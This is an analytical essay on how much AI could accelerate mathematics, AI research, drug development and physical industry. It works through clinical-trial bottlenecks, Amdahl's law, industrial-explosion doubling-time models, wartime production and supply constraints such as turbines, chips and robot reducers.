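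One of these records, from the nanoGPT contest, is closely related to AI research. Competitors try to train a small language model as fast as possible. They have cut the training time about 700-fold since 2019, but the five contributions credited to AI account for only a small part of that, which is hard to reconcile with a doubled pace at Anthropic. METR suggests that AI companies may be keeping their best improvements secret, in which case the public record would understate the pace of research. Anthropic also limits how much its public models help with developing frontier AI.

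METR said in August that mathematics was probably accelerating, but called the evidence weak. The number of new papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, roughly doubled between January and July, but many papers add little. Better evidence came from lists of open problems that mathematicians wrote before AI could solve any of them. AI helped solve three of these problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, which Levent Alpöge and Claude disproved in three or more dimensions.

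The case became much stronger in the autumn. According to Patel, OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. METR had called that list too sparse to show a trend, because mathematicians had solved only one of the problems. A second solution can't establish a trend either, but Patel also reports that AI is producing hundreds of important results that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had spent decades trying to reach.

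Mathematical discovery has therefore sped up sharply, as has the discovery of software vulnerabilities. Famous results probably exaggerate the speed-up in mathematics, though, because AI companies choose famous problems partly for publicity and can spend heavily on them. The results are also too recent to show whether the pace is still rising.

### How far quick checking explains the order

Patel argues that AI advances fastest where it can check its answers, and he describes mathematics as wholly verifiable. Quick checks help developers train models, and the trained models can use these checks to discard their mistakes.

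But optimisation results can also be checked quickly. Training an image classifier for one of METR's records takes about two seconds, and testing each version of Stockfish only requires running many games. So the speed of checking can't explain why these records haven't accelerated.

The number of separate problems may explain part of the difference between fields. A large program contains many flaws, and finding one doesn't make the others much harder to find. Mathematics has thousands of open questions. In optimisation, however, everyone is trying to improve the same few numbers, and each gain makes the next one harder. Funding also matters, and Anthropic alone has pledged up to $100 million in free AI use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

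If this is right, some of the current surge comes from AI clearing a backlog. Suppose programmers would have found a program's remaining flaws over twenty years, and AI finds them in two. The pace multiplier is 10 for those two years, then falls sharply unless programmers keep adding new flaws. Counts of solved problems can therefore look explosive for a while even without a feedback loop.

Philosopher Toby Ord objects in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that proof is only part of mathematics, and that there is "very little evidence that [AI systems] can ask powerful questions" or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Both can be right, but a forecast of mathematics should distinguish solving problems from producing new ideas, because only problem-solving has clearly accelerated.

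Patel argues that the missing ability matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, he says, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method trains better models. He thinks, for example, that researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier, because many of the ideas were already available. Current AI is good at trying thousands of combinations of known ideas.

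This is a good argument for expecting more algorithmic progress, but checking costs much more in AI research than in mathematics. A company can test small versions of a method cheaply, but it can't be sure the gain will hold in a large model until it trains one. If AI suggests ten times as many methods and the company can afford only twice as many large training runs, someone still has to choose which methods to test at large scale. That choice requires the kind of judgement on which AI still does worst in METR's tests.

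## Medicine, where discovery is fast and trials are slow

Finding out whether a drug works requires giving it to people and waiting, whereas a computer can check a proof within hours. Clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026), a webinar announcement from the health data company IQVIA. Roland (2026) adds in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that development times matched the longest of the past decade.

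This is weak evidence about AI, because a drug that finished in 2025 typically entered trials around 2015, before today's models existed. But it shows how long a drug designed now would take if trials stayed as they are.

### From target to approval

A drug project starts with a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. Researchers look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it and test it in cells and animals. Phase I trials check safety and dose in a few dozen people. Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, often in a few hundred patients, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. Finally, a regulator reviews the evidence.

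| Step | Years | What takes the time | Drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | 1 | Thinking and laboratory work | – |
| Finding and improving a molecule | 2.5 | Laboratory work and thinking | – |
| Tests in cells and animals | 1 | Laboratory work and animals' bodies | – |
| Phase I | 1.5 | The human body | 55% |
| Phase II | 3 | Recruiting patients and the human body | 33% |
| Phase III | 3 | Recruiting patients and the human body | 60% |
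| Gaps between trials | 1.5 | Planning, decisions and raising money | – |
| Review | 1 | The regulator | 90% |

The years from Phase I to review add up to 10, which is IQVIA's figure. The pass rates multiply to about one in ten, the success rate that Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* gives for drugs entering trials. The 4.5 years before trials and the split between steps are round numbers for illustration, except for the gaps, which the IQVIA Institute put at about 17 months in 2024, down from 32 in 2022. It later reported a rise of 3 months. Companies can shorten the gaps fairly easily because nobody has to wait for a patient's body to respond during them.

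At these rates, of 1,000 drugs that enter trials, 550 pass Phase I, about 180 pass Phase II and just under 100 are approved. Phase II is the hardest step because it is often the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients.

Costs also rise as a drug moves from design to trials. A small team can design a molecule, but a Phase III trial requires paying for hospitals, doctors and years of monitoring. OpenAI reports that the cost of developing a drug doubles roughly every nine years, which makes it about eight times as high as it was 27 years ago.

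### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to any process with steps that follow one another. If p is the fraction of the original time that goes to the improved steps, and these become k times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If a drug needs 4.5 years of work before trials, 6.5 years in trials and 1 year in review, the first stage takes 37.5% of the total time. Making that stage ten times as fast would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. With IQVIA's figure of 10 years for trials and review, the first stage's share falls to 31% and the overall speed-up to 1.4 times. Even if AI found the perfect molecule instantly, the drug would still need those 10 years of trials and review.

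The next table uses the step lengths above. Each change comes on top of the earlier ones.

| Change | Years per drug | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 1 |
| Work before trials goes ten times as fast | 10.5 | 1.4 |
| No gaps between trials | 9 | 1.6 |
| Review takes a month | 8 | 1.8 |
| Trials take half as long | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Trials and review take one year in all | 1.5 | 10 |

A single drug can therefore be developed ten times faster only if trials become very short. A scenario that includes brilliant drug design but leaves out trials accounts for only about a 1.4-fold speed-up.

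### Time per drug and drugs per year

Medicine could produce many more drugs a year without developing any single drug faster, just as a motorway with more lanes carries more cars without making each journey quicker.

Roland reports that companies launched 79 new substances worldwide in 2025. At a success rate of one in ten, that requires roughly 790 drugs to enter trials each year. If AI tripled the number of candidates and raised the success rate to one in three, launches would rise tenfold, to roughly 790 a year, even if each drug still took 14 years.

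But the extra drugs would arrive late. A higher success rate in Phase III would help within a few years, while a new molecule would have to pass through every phase. In the Plan A scenario, doctors can cure cancer in 2035. At the 2025 pace, a drug approved in 2035 would have entered trials in 2025, so the scenario requires much shorter trials or a cure that is already in development.

More candidates also need more volunteers. Better drugs help here, because a strong effect is easier to detect. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect is

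patients per group ≈ 16 × (spread / effect)²

where the spread is the standard deviation of the outcome among patients. If the effect is a fifth of the spread, the trial needs 400 patients in each of two groups. Suppose it recruits 400 a year and follows each patient for a year, for a total of three years. A drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many patients, so recruitment takes six months and the trial a year and a half.

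An even better drug couldn't bring this trial below one year, because the last patient would still need a year of follow-up. Shortening the follow-up requires a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, as blood pressure does for strokes. If a blood test after three months could replace the year of follow-up, the trial would take nine months.

Surrogates can mislead, though. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, assuming this would save lives, until a large trial showed that some of these drugs increased deaths.

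### Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up

Amodei bases his forecast on a small number of major discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing or new kinds of microscopes, that let researchers measure living things or intervene in them precisely. He estimates that about one such discovery is made each year and that together they drive more than half of all progress in biology.

He argues that talent limits how often such discoveries happen. The same few people often make several, which suggests skill more than lucky experiments. Many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Successful projects often had little money, so funding alone doesn't explain them. Most also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. He therefore pictures AI as a virtual biologist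 that plans experiments, directs laboratory robots and invents new methods. He thinks people underestimate AI when they imagine it as a tool for analysing data.

The CRISPR delay is good evidence that people overlook things. The other examples are weaker because they were chosen in hindsight, and nobody keeps a list of the cheap, neglected projects that failed. Scientists who make several discoveries may also have better laboratories. Still, a tenfold rise in major discoveries seems plausible if AI becomes as capable as Amodei assumes.

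Patients would not notice faster discovery until much later. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could be used to edit genes, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in 2023. If AI had discovered this in 1990, the treatment would have come decades earlier, but it might still have taken eleven years to develop and approve.

Amodei replies that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so companies need huge studies to show it is worth taking. Covid vaccines worked very well and were approved in nine months. He thinks a pace of about a year per drug is realistic for treatments that good, which leaves time for a few attempts in a row within 5 to 10 years. The last row of the table above assumes a year per drug, which gives a tenfold speed-up.

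But Covid vaccines were an unusually easy case. Infections were so common that the trials produced results within months, and governments paid companies to start manufacturing before those results were in. The reply works well for other infections and for some cancers and inherited diseases, but badly for drugs that prevent slow diseases such as dementia or heart disease.

Asimov Press objects that Amodei, in an interview, mixed up a trial's chance of success with its speed. Most AI work in biology aims to improve the chance of success, while speed depends on practical matters such as recruitment. But the two are partly linked, because a trial of a more effective drug needs fewer patients. The magazine's other objection is harder to answer. AI has to learn from human data to design better drugs, and those data come from trials, especially small early ones. Companies could run many more of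 these small trials, but somebody would have to pay for them and find volunteers.

Medicinal chemist Derek Lowe doubts that biology can progress like computing. In 2007 Andy Grove, the former head of Intel, criticised drug companies for lacking the urgency of chipmakers. Lowe replied that engineers designed chips but nobody designed the body, as Buntz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*. At an Anthropic event in June 2026, Amodei agreed that biology is a "super messy evolved system" but argued that AI could make sense of it, though he said he couldn't be confident. Lotte Bjerre Knudsen, who led the research behind the weight-loss drug Wegovy, expects better targets and smarter trials, but thinks people will have to listen to Lowe "probably for another 10 years".

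So far the evidence on data favours Lowe somewhat. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI's clearest breakthroughs come mostly in fields that already had good data, such as structural biology. Amodei answers that AI would invent better ways of measuring. He may be right, but AI has to do so before the tenfold speed-up can spread to fields where data are poor.

Ageing is the hardest case for him. He suggests that human lifespan could double, and mentions drugs that already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%. A rat experiment takes a few years, but a trial that starts with healthy 60-year-olds would need decades to show a difference in deaths. Researchers could measure a biological marker of ageing instead, but they couldn't fully trust it until they had seen that changing the marker lengthens lives. They could also test drugs on people in their nineties, roughly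 one in five of whom die each year. A strong effect would be visible within two or three years, though it wouldn't establish whether a 50-year-old should start taking the drug.

Some of Amodei's forecasts also go beyond a hundred years of ordinary progress. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and suggests that AI could reduce them by 95% or more. At 2% a year, they would fall by 87% in a century and take almost 150 years to fall by 95%. Reaching his figure would therefore require either more than a tenfold speed-up or a break with the past trend.

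### Drugs designed with AI

The early steps are already faster. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude designed proteins that stick to a chosen target, which used to take a specialist weeks or months per target. Claude succeeded for 14 of 15 targets, and between 22% and 35% of its designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15%.

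Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has gone much further. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), used AI to identify the target and design the molecule. The company took 18 months to find the molecule and 30 months to get from starting the target search to finishing the first human tests, according to AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*. The same steps take six years in the table above, so rentosertib was about 2.4 times as fast.

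In the next trial, 54 patients took rentosertib in one of three doses and 17 took a placebo. Patients on 60 mg once a day could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air on average after 12 weeks. That is encouraging for a disease that usually gets worse, but only 18 patients took this dose, and the trial mainly tested safety.

Insilico Medicine gave the drug to the first Phase III patient on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, longer than the 30 months it took to get from the search for a target to the end of the first human tests. AI sped up the thinking, and the rest of the work now takes up most of the schedule.

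A single drug could be a lucky exception, so Roland's comparison of small biotech companies is more informative. Over the latest three years, 75% of drugs developed with AI passed Phase I, a substantially higher share than at similar companies that didn't use AI. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well, and too few drugs have finished Phase III to compare.

If 75% of drugs passed Phase I instead of the 55% in the table, and nothing else changed, each drug entering trials would have a 13% chance of approval instead of 10%. Companies would get about a third more approved drugs from the same number of candidates.

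The results also fit how most of these companies use AI, which is to design molecules for targets biologists already know. Better molecules should be safer, which helps in Phase I, but a well-made molecule still fails in Phase II if its target plays little part in the disease. Amodei's forecast depends on AI improving the choice of targets, and a rising Phase II pass rate would be the best early sign of that. The group of drugs is small, though, and success rates for the whole industry haven't changed.

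There is no sign yet of a surge in drug candidates either. BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades* reports 22,940 drugs in development at the start of 2026, down from 23,875 a year earlier. Citeline, which counts them, thinks that a change in its method may explain the drop and that the number has been roughly flat for several years.

### What regulators can change

Regulators have begun to adapt. The FDA has published draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their applications. Roland reports that Japan's regulator has created the post of Chief AI Technology Officer and published a plan for using AI in its own work. In 2025 the FDA also introduced vouchers that promise selected companies a decision within one or two months of a complete application instead of the usual ten to twelve.

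Cutting regulatory review from a year to a month would make the 14.5-year path only 7% faster. Regulators have more influence through the evidence they demand. Accepting a surrogate endpoint, or one large trial instead of two, can save years, but it risks approving drugs that don't help.

A scenario in which regulation keeps medicine slow should therefore specify which rule causes the delay. A review deadline and the FDA's 15-day notice period are both easy to change, but regulators would need good scientific reasons to stop waiting for a disease to progress.

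### More ideas than anyone can test

Discovery also has slow steps, mostly in the laboratory. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. Saving that much time in a 40-hour week would make a scientist about 1.2 times as productive.

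In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that about 41% of the scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Around 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Hall cautions that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

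A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year does better choosing from a hundred than from twenty, provided it can tell which are promising. But checking AI's suggestions takes time, and 46% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking the output. Codreanu and colleagues also report a shift towards safer questions, which would make discoveries like CRISPR less likely.

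Automated laboratories could work through the backlog. James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, told Hall that these labs are so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder. The labs can also be very expensive.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions and modelled what would happen if AI did every part of research except the physical work. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, it estimated that output with the same budget would rise 15- to 16-fold in fields such as computing but only three- to fourfold in biology and chemistry, where physical work takes up about 40% of researchers' time.

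Amdahl's law would give at most 2.5 for those fields (1 ÷ 0.4). The estimate is higher because a laboratory that saves money on thinking can spend it on more experiments. The earlier formula for a laboratory with a fixed budget gives 3.1 if σ is 0.2 and 3.7 if σ is 0.3, assuming that the non-physical work, which takes 60% of the time, also accounts for 60% of costs. The two methods agree well, though both are only models. Anthropic's version may be too optimistic because it doesn't fully count the cost of equipment and materials.

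Anthropic's model gives a factor of 1.41 for chemistry, even if every chemist used today's AI. Amodei's tenfold rate is therefore well beyond what AI could do for laboratory science now, and beyond what it could do later without robots or better methods. He expects AI to develop those methods, so the estimates don't refute him, but they show how much of his forecast depends on improving laboratory work.

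Biology also has its own feedback loops. The cost of reading a genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude in a few decades, and cheap sequencing speeds up the search for the next tool. AI could strengthen this loop considerably, since researchers can use a better microscope or cell model as soon as it works.

The feedback loop that relies on human data is slower. More trials would teach AI to design better drugs, which would make further trials more worthwhile, but each round takes at least as long as an early trial. If an early trial takes two years, a decade allows at most five rounds. Each round could bring a large improvement, but the rounds couldn't keep getting shorter unless the trials did.

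## Energy, construction and robots, where building time sets the speed

Energy, construction and manufacturing can't grow faster than their stock of power stations, factories and machines can produce another stock of the same size, just as medicine's slowest feedback loop can't run faster than an early trial. If doubling the stock takes five years, the sector can grow by about 15% a year. Two years allows about 41%, and one year allows 100%.

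The doubling time depends on how much the stock produces, how much of it wears out and how much of the output goes into new capacity. Suppose a stock worth 100 produces 40 a year, and 10 of that replaces worn-out machines. If the other 30 all goes into new capacity, the stock grows by 30% a year and doubles in 2.6 years. If people consume 20 of the 30, the stock grows by 10% a year and takes more than seven years to double.

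Better software can shorten this time by keeping machines running at night, scheduling deliveries and preventing faulty parts. But no machine can run for more than 24 hours a day, and a perfectly managed steel mill still needs ore and electricity. Eventually one input becomes the binding constraint, meaning that more of any other input would barely increase the speed. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, from a series of posts on automated economies, calculates that a fully automated economy with today's technology and round-the-clock production could double in about 7 months at best, with energy as its tightest limit. Free energy would cut the time only to about 5.5 months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

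### The argument for an industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical output that begins once robots can build more robots and everything those robots need. *The Industrial Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, predicts that it will start later and proceed more slowly than the explosion in AI. Robot technology improves more slowly than AI, and building a robot takes longer than copying a program.

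Industry also has an advantage over software, because a second identical factory doubles output without any new ideas. In Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth, automating all production brings the sum to 1 by itself, which is enough for steady exponential growth. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, describes three phases in which AI first directs human workers, then machines build more machines without people, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for doubling times of a week.

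Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates a doubling time from government data:

1. American input–output tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium.
2. Robots and computers replace all the workers, at an estimated cost.
3. All output goes into new capacity, and the mix of industries shifts towards whatever makes the whole system grow fastest.

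The resulting doubling time is about a year, or well under two years when construction delays are included. Making robots and chips ten times more expensive hardly changes it, because they are a small part of the total cost. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have nobody to work in them, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce.

The first doubling would take longer, because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the change industry by industry, on the condition that living standards don't fall. It uses the power supply as the best single measure of the economy's size. If half of output goes into new capacity and construction takes half a year, the power supply doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3.

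Without construction delays, and with consumption held at today's level, the first three doublings take 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years. This acceleration is temporary, although it looks superexponential. The doubling time then levels off at about one year because the economy has finished shifting towards machinery. After that, copying factories produces only exponential growth. Physical sectors can keep following AI's growth curve only if AI also keeps finding faster ways to make things.

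The later posts in the series suggest how it might. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* shortens the doubling time to four to eight months by using cheaper, short-lived equipment and picking the best production methods since 1947. *Part 4* designs solar power systems to last one year instead of 25. Such a system could generate the energy used to build it in about ten days, so the energy supply could double within weeks. But it needs solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and according to the post, robots and chips might take longer to reproduce than power.

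AI 2027 also estimates about a year, but its argument is much rougher. A car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, so perhaps a fully robotic economy could copy itself as quickly. This comparison leaves out the factory's suppliers. A car plant mostly assembles parts, and it would take far longer to produce cars weighing as much as its share of the steel mills, mines and power stations that supply it. Binder's tables include those suppliers and still give about a year, which supports AI 2027's estimate despite the gap in its argument. The scenario also mentions insects, which can double in weeks. They show that fast copying is physically possible, but not that anybody could soon design a factory that does it.

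| What doubles | Doubling time | Growth per year | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| World economy today | About 20 years | 3.5% | – |
| Power supply, first time (*Part 2*) | 4.3 years | 17% | Full automation, half of output reinvested |
| Power supply, second time (*Part 2*) | 2.3 years | 35% | Same |
| Industrial output (Binder) | 20 months | 52% | Shift to machinery complete, half reinvested |
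| Industrial output (Binder) | 1 year | 100% | Same, but everything reinvested |
| Robot economy (AI 2027) | 1 year or less | 100% or more | Superintelligent managers |
| Industrial output (*Part 3*) | 4 to 8 months | 180 to 700% | Best known production methods |

All these estimates assume machines that can do essentially all physical work. Binder says current systems are not close to doing even all the cognitive work. He also argues a few tasks that still needed people wouldn't stop the explosion. If people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could rise 20-fold before labour ran short. His argument seems right for tasks that anyone can learn in a few months, but not for skilled trades.

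But an automated sector could start small. In a simplified version of the *Part 2* model, investing 13% of GDP in self-copying factories doubles the economy in about five years, while investing only 0.1% doubles it in about twelve. One permissive region could therefore start an industrial explosion, which makes slow regulation elsewhere a weaker reason to rule one out.

### What wartime conversion shows

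AI 2027 predicts that governments will convert factories as they did in the Second World War, when car plants switched to making planes and tanks. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares how fast yearly production grew before and after several such shocks. The table converts these growth rates into doubling times.

| Product | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
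|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 3 years | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 9 months | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 2.5 years | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | Almost no growth | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | Almost no growth | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 7 years | 2.5 years |

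The most comparable wartime cases suggest that output of established robot types could double every 10 to 16 months. But wartime growth relied on taking factories, workers and steel away from other products, so it shows how quickly one product can take over existing capacity, not how quickly total capacity can grow. Once a country has converted its car plants, further growth requires new plants.

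Converting car factories could still greatly increase robot production. Denain and Rivière estimate that a factory can make about as many humanoid robots per square foot as cars. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so a tenth of the floor space used to make them would be enough for about 8 million humanoids a year.

### What the order books show

Power equipment is the clearest current shortage. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the company is already taking reservations for 2031. *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reports lead times of three years or more. If Siemens takes three years to clear its backlog of nearly 70 GW, it delivers about 23 GW a year, yet it received orders for 15 GW in a single quarter.

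Siemens also plans to expand its transformer manufacturing capacity by 50% by 2030. Starting from 2026, that is about 11% a year, which would double capacity in just under seven years. Manufacturers may be cautious because they fear the boom will end. If so, firm long-term orders would speed them up. But their planned growth is still far below the 41% a year needed to double capacity every two years.

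A new power station then has to join the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American projects completed in 2023 typically took nearly five years from requesting a connection to operating, compared with less than two years for those completed in 2008. Much of that time goes to studies, approvals and disputes over who pays for new lines. AI could speed up the studies, but building the lines would still take time.

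Chip plants also take years to build. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Its first Japanese plant took from 2022 to late 2024. If chip-making capacity could double only once every three-year construction cycle, it would grow by about 26% a year. Companies can build many plants at once, but only if the suppliers of specialised machines expand too.

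In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one reader thinks advanced chips could become the main bottleneck, perhaps only after several doublings. The post's author replies that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that starting more plants early can make up for long lead times. Starting early would help, but a missing part with no substitute can hold up production even if it is a small share of the cost. The author also concedes that a larger sector of the model could hide a chip bottleneck. The whole method has this weakness, because a table of 400 industries can show ample machinery while one essential machine is sold out for years.

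AI research depends less on new factories. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates obstacles to better AI, such as computing power, from obstacles to automating the economy, such as the time to build factories. If both are severe, AI has to improve a little, help build more chip factories, and then improve a little more, over decades. In AI 2027, AI avoids the first obstacle by using existing chips more efficiently. Even if that works, only the software can improve without waiting for factories.

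### Fifty years of decline in construction

American construction has been getting less productive for half a century. The Richmond Fed's *Five Decades of Decline* reports that output per worker fell by more than 30% between 1970 and 2020, while it doubled in the economy as a whole. A firm whose productivity has fallen by 30% needs 43% more workers to put up the same building in the same time. The Becker Friedman Institute puts the decline at about 40% in the raw data. Chicago Booth reports that construction productivity fell in 16 of 29 countries between 1996 and 2019, so the problem isn't only American.

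Some of the decline in construction productivity may be measurement error, since official prices don't fully account for better insulation and materials. The Richmond Fed cites an estimate that this hides at most half a percentage point of growth a year. Adding that back would make productivity roughly flat, still far behind other industries. The number of homes built per worker, which doesn't depend on prices, shows a similar pattern.

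*The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2023) finds that builders also became worse at turning materials into buildings. States with more productive builders didn't gain a larger share of construction work, and may have lost some, whereas in most industries the best producers take business from the rest.

The decline in construction productivity is strong evidence against expecting software alone to transform the industry, because computers, design programs and mobile phones all arrived during it. It is weaker evidence against robots, which would directly relieve the shortage of workers. Construction productivity also grew rapidly after the Second World War, which shows that the work can be made more productive. The Richmond Fed finds it plausible that land-use rules caused the decline by keeping projects and firms small. If so,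 projects using robots would face the same rules.

Slow construction affects every sector that needs buildings. Construction was only about 4.5% of American GDP in 2024, but the Richmond Fed cites an estimate that incomes would be about 10% higher today if construction productivity had grown by 1% a year since 1970.

### How many robots there are, and what they can do

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They warn against extrapolating this trend, because most humanoids can't yet do much useful work and buyers mainly want them for research or publicity. Robotic arms, which do useful work, numbered about 570,000 and were doubling every eight years.

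Forecasts are also modest. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* reports that the International Federation of Robotics expects 619,000 robot installations in 2026. The consultancy Roland Berger expects sales of industrial automation equipment to grow by 6 to 7% a year for the rest of the decade, a rate that would double sales in 10 to 12 years. The market for established industrial robots is therefore not growing explosively yet.

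A reliable general-purpose robot would change that. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour and pays for itself in six weeks of continuous work. If the robot worked at a quarter of a person's speed and spent half its time idle or under repair, it would need 48 weeks but still be a good investment. But failures can also take up a person's time. A robot that handles 1,000 objects a day and drops 1% of them needs someone nearby to deal with ten mistakes a day.

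Physical skills might also take much longer to arrive than cognitive skills did. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives an example in which physical work needs ten million times as much computing as cognitive work. In the example, AI can do cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The gap is about 80 years mainly because computing is assumed to grow by only about 22% a year. If computing doubled every year, the gap would be 23 years. Both the computing ratio and the growth rate are rough assumptions, so the example suggests that physical work could lag but doesn't reliably predict by how long.

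If robots become capable, parts will limit production for a while. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that robot makers could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year even if they bought the world's whole supply of reducers. New factories take at best 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though refitting an American car plant can take as little as 6 months.

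If demand for capable robots surges at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. AI 2027 describes production of a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, by the end of 2028. That figure includes robots other than humanoids, and superintelligent AI manages the factories, whereas Denain and Rivière assume ordinary managers. Still, better management would have to save at least two years in a process that consists largely of building and testing production lines.

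In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a sceptic expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a fully working humanoid robot to 100 million or a billion of them. Starting from 1,000 robots, that is 17 to 20 doublings of 6 to 14 months each, which implies growth almost as fast as Binder's. They disagree mainly about when a good enough robot will exist, which nobody can work out from factory data.

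### Which limits can give way

Some obstacles that are severe today may be easy to remove, and there may be absolute limits that nobody has noticed yet. The current obstacles are of three kinds: fixed limits, inputs that people can expand only slowly, and limits that a different design can avoid.

| Obstacle | Kind | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Fixed | Building upwards uses it better but doesn't add any |
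| Heat disposal | Fixed on Earth | Solar power adds less heat than nuclear or fossil fuels |
| Metal ores | Fixed, but far off for most metals | Poorer deposits, recycling, substitutes |
| Gas turbines and transformers | Slow but expandable | New factories, firm orders |
| Chip plants | Slow but expandable | More plants at once, if machine suppliers keep up |
| Electricians and other skilled trades | Slow but expandable | Training, higher pay, later robots |
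| Reducers | Slow but expandable | New suppliers, simpler robot hands |
| Grid connections | Partly avoidable | Power stations next to the user |
| Oil | Avoidable | Electricity, at some cost in speed |
| Low construction productivity | Avoidable in principle | Larger projects, factory-made parts, robots |
| Robots' lack of skill | Avoidable in principle | Better AI |

Mining is only about 1% of output, Binder notes, so it can become much more expensive without slowing growth much. *Part 1* estimates that mining poorer copper, nickel, lead and zinc ores could require two to three times as much equipment, which would lengthen a doubling time of 10.6 months by only about a week. Oil is a greater constraint, since expanding the economy's capital fourfold would use up most of the reserves. Switching to solar or nuclear power at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years than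 one.

Heat is a firmer limit. The world uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If the energy came from nuclear or fossil fuels, six doublings of energy use would bring waste heat to about 1% of that sunlight, which would have about two thirds of the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Six doublings would take 30 years if energy use doubled every five years, but only six years if it doubled every year. Forecasts of very fast physical growth therefore have to include limits that most forecasts can safely ignore.

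Most of the obstacles people cite today are in the expandable group, so they suggest several slow years rather than permanently slow growth. Avoiding one obstacle can also lead to another. For example, a company that builds its own gas power station no longer has to wait for a grid connection, but it does have to wait for turbines.

### Data centres and everyone else

AI's growth already depends on physical construction, because it needs data centres. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* reports that some of those under construction will use as much power as a city. Data centres and new factories have ended two decades of nearly flat electricity demand in the United States. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* describes a mismatch in timing, because demand that once took decades to build up now arrives within a few years.

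A small sector can grow much faster than its suppliers for a while. Suppose data centres use 5% of a country's electricity and double their use every two years, while total supply grows by 3% a year.

| Year | Total supply | Data centres | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| 2 | 106 | 10 | 96 |
| 4 | 113 | 20 | 93 |
| 6 | 119 | 40 | 79 |

For the first two years, data centres can grow without leaving other users less electricity than they had at the start. By year 6, other users have a sixth less. Before then, supply would have to grow faster, data centres would have to grow more slowly or get more computing from each unit of power, or other users would have to cut back.

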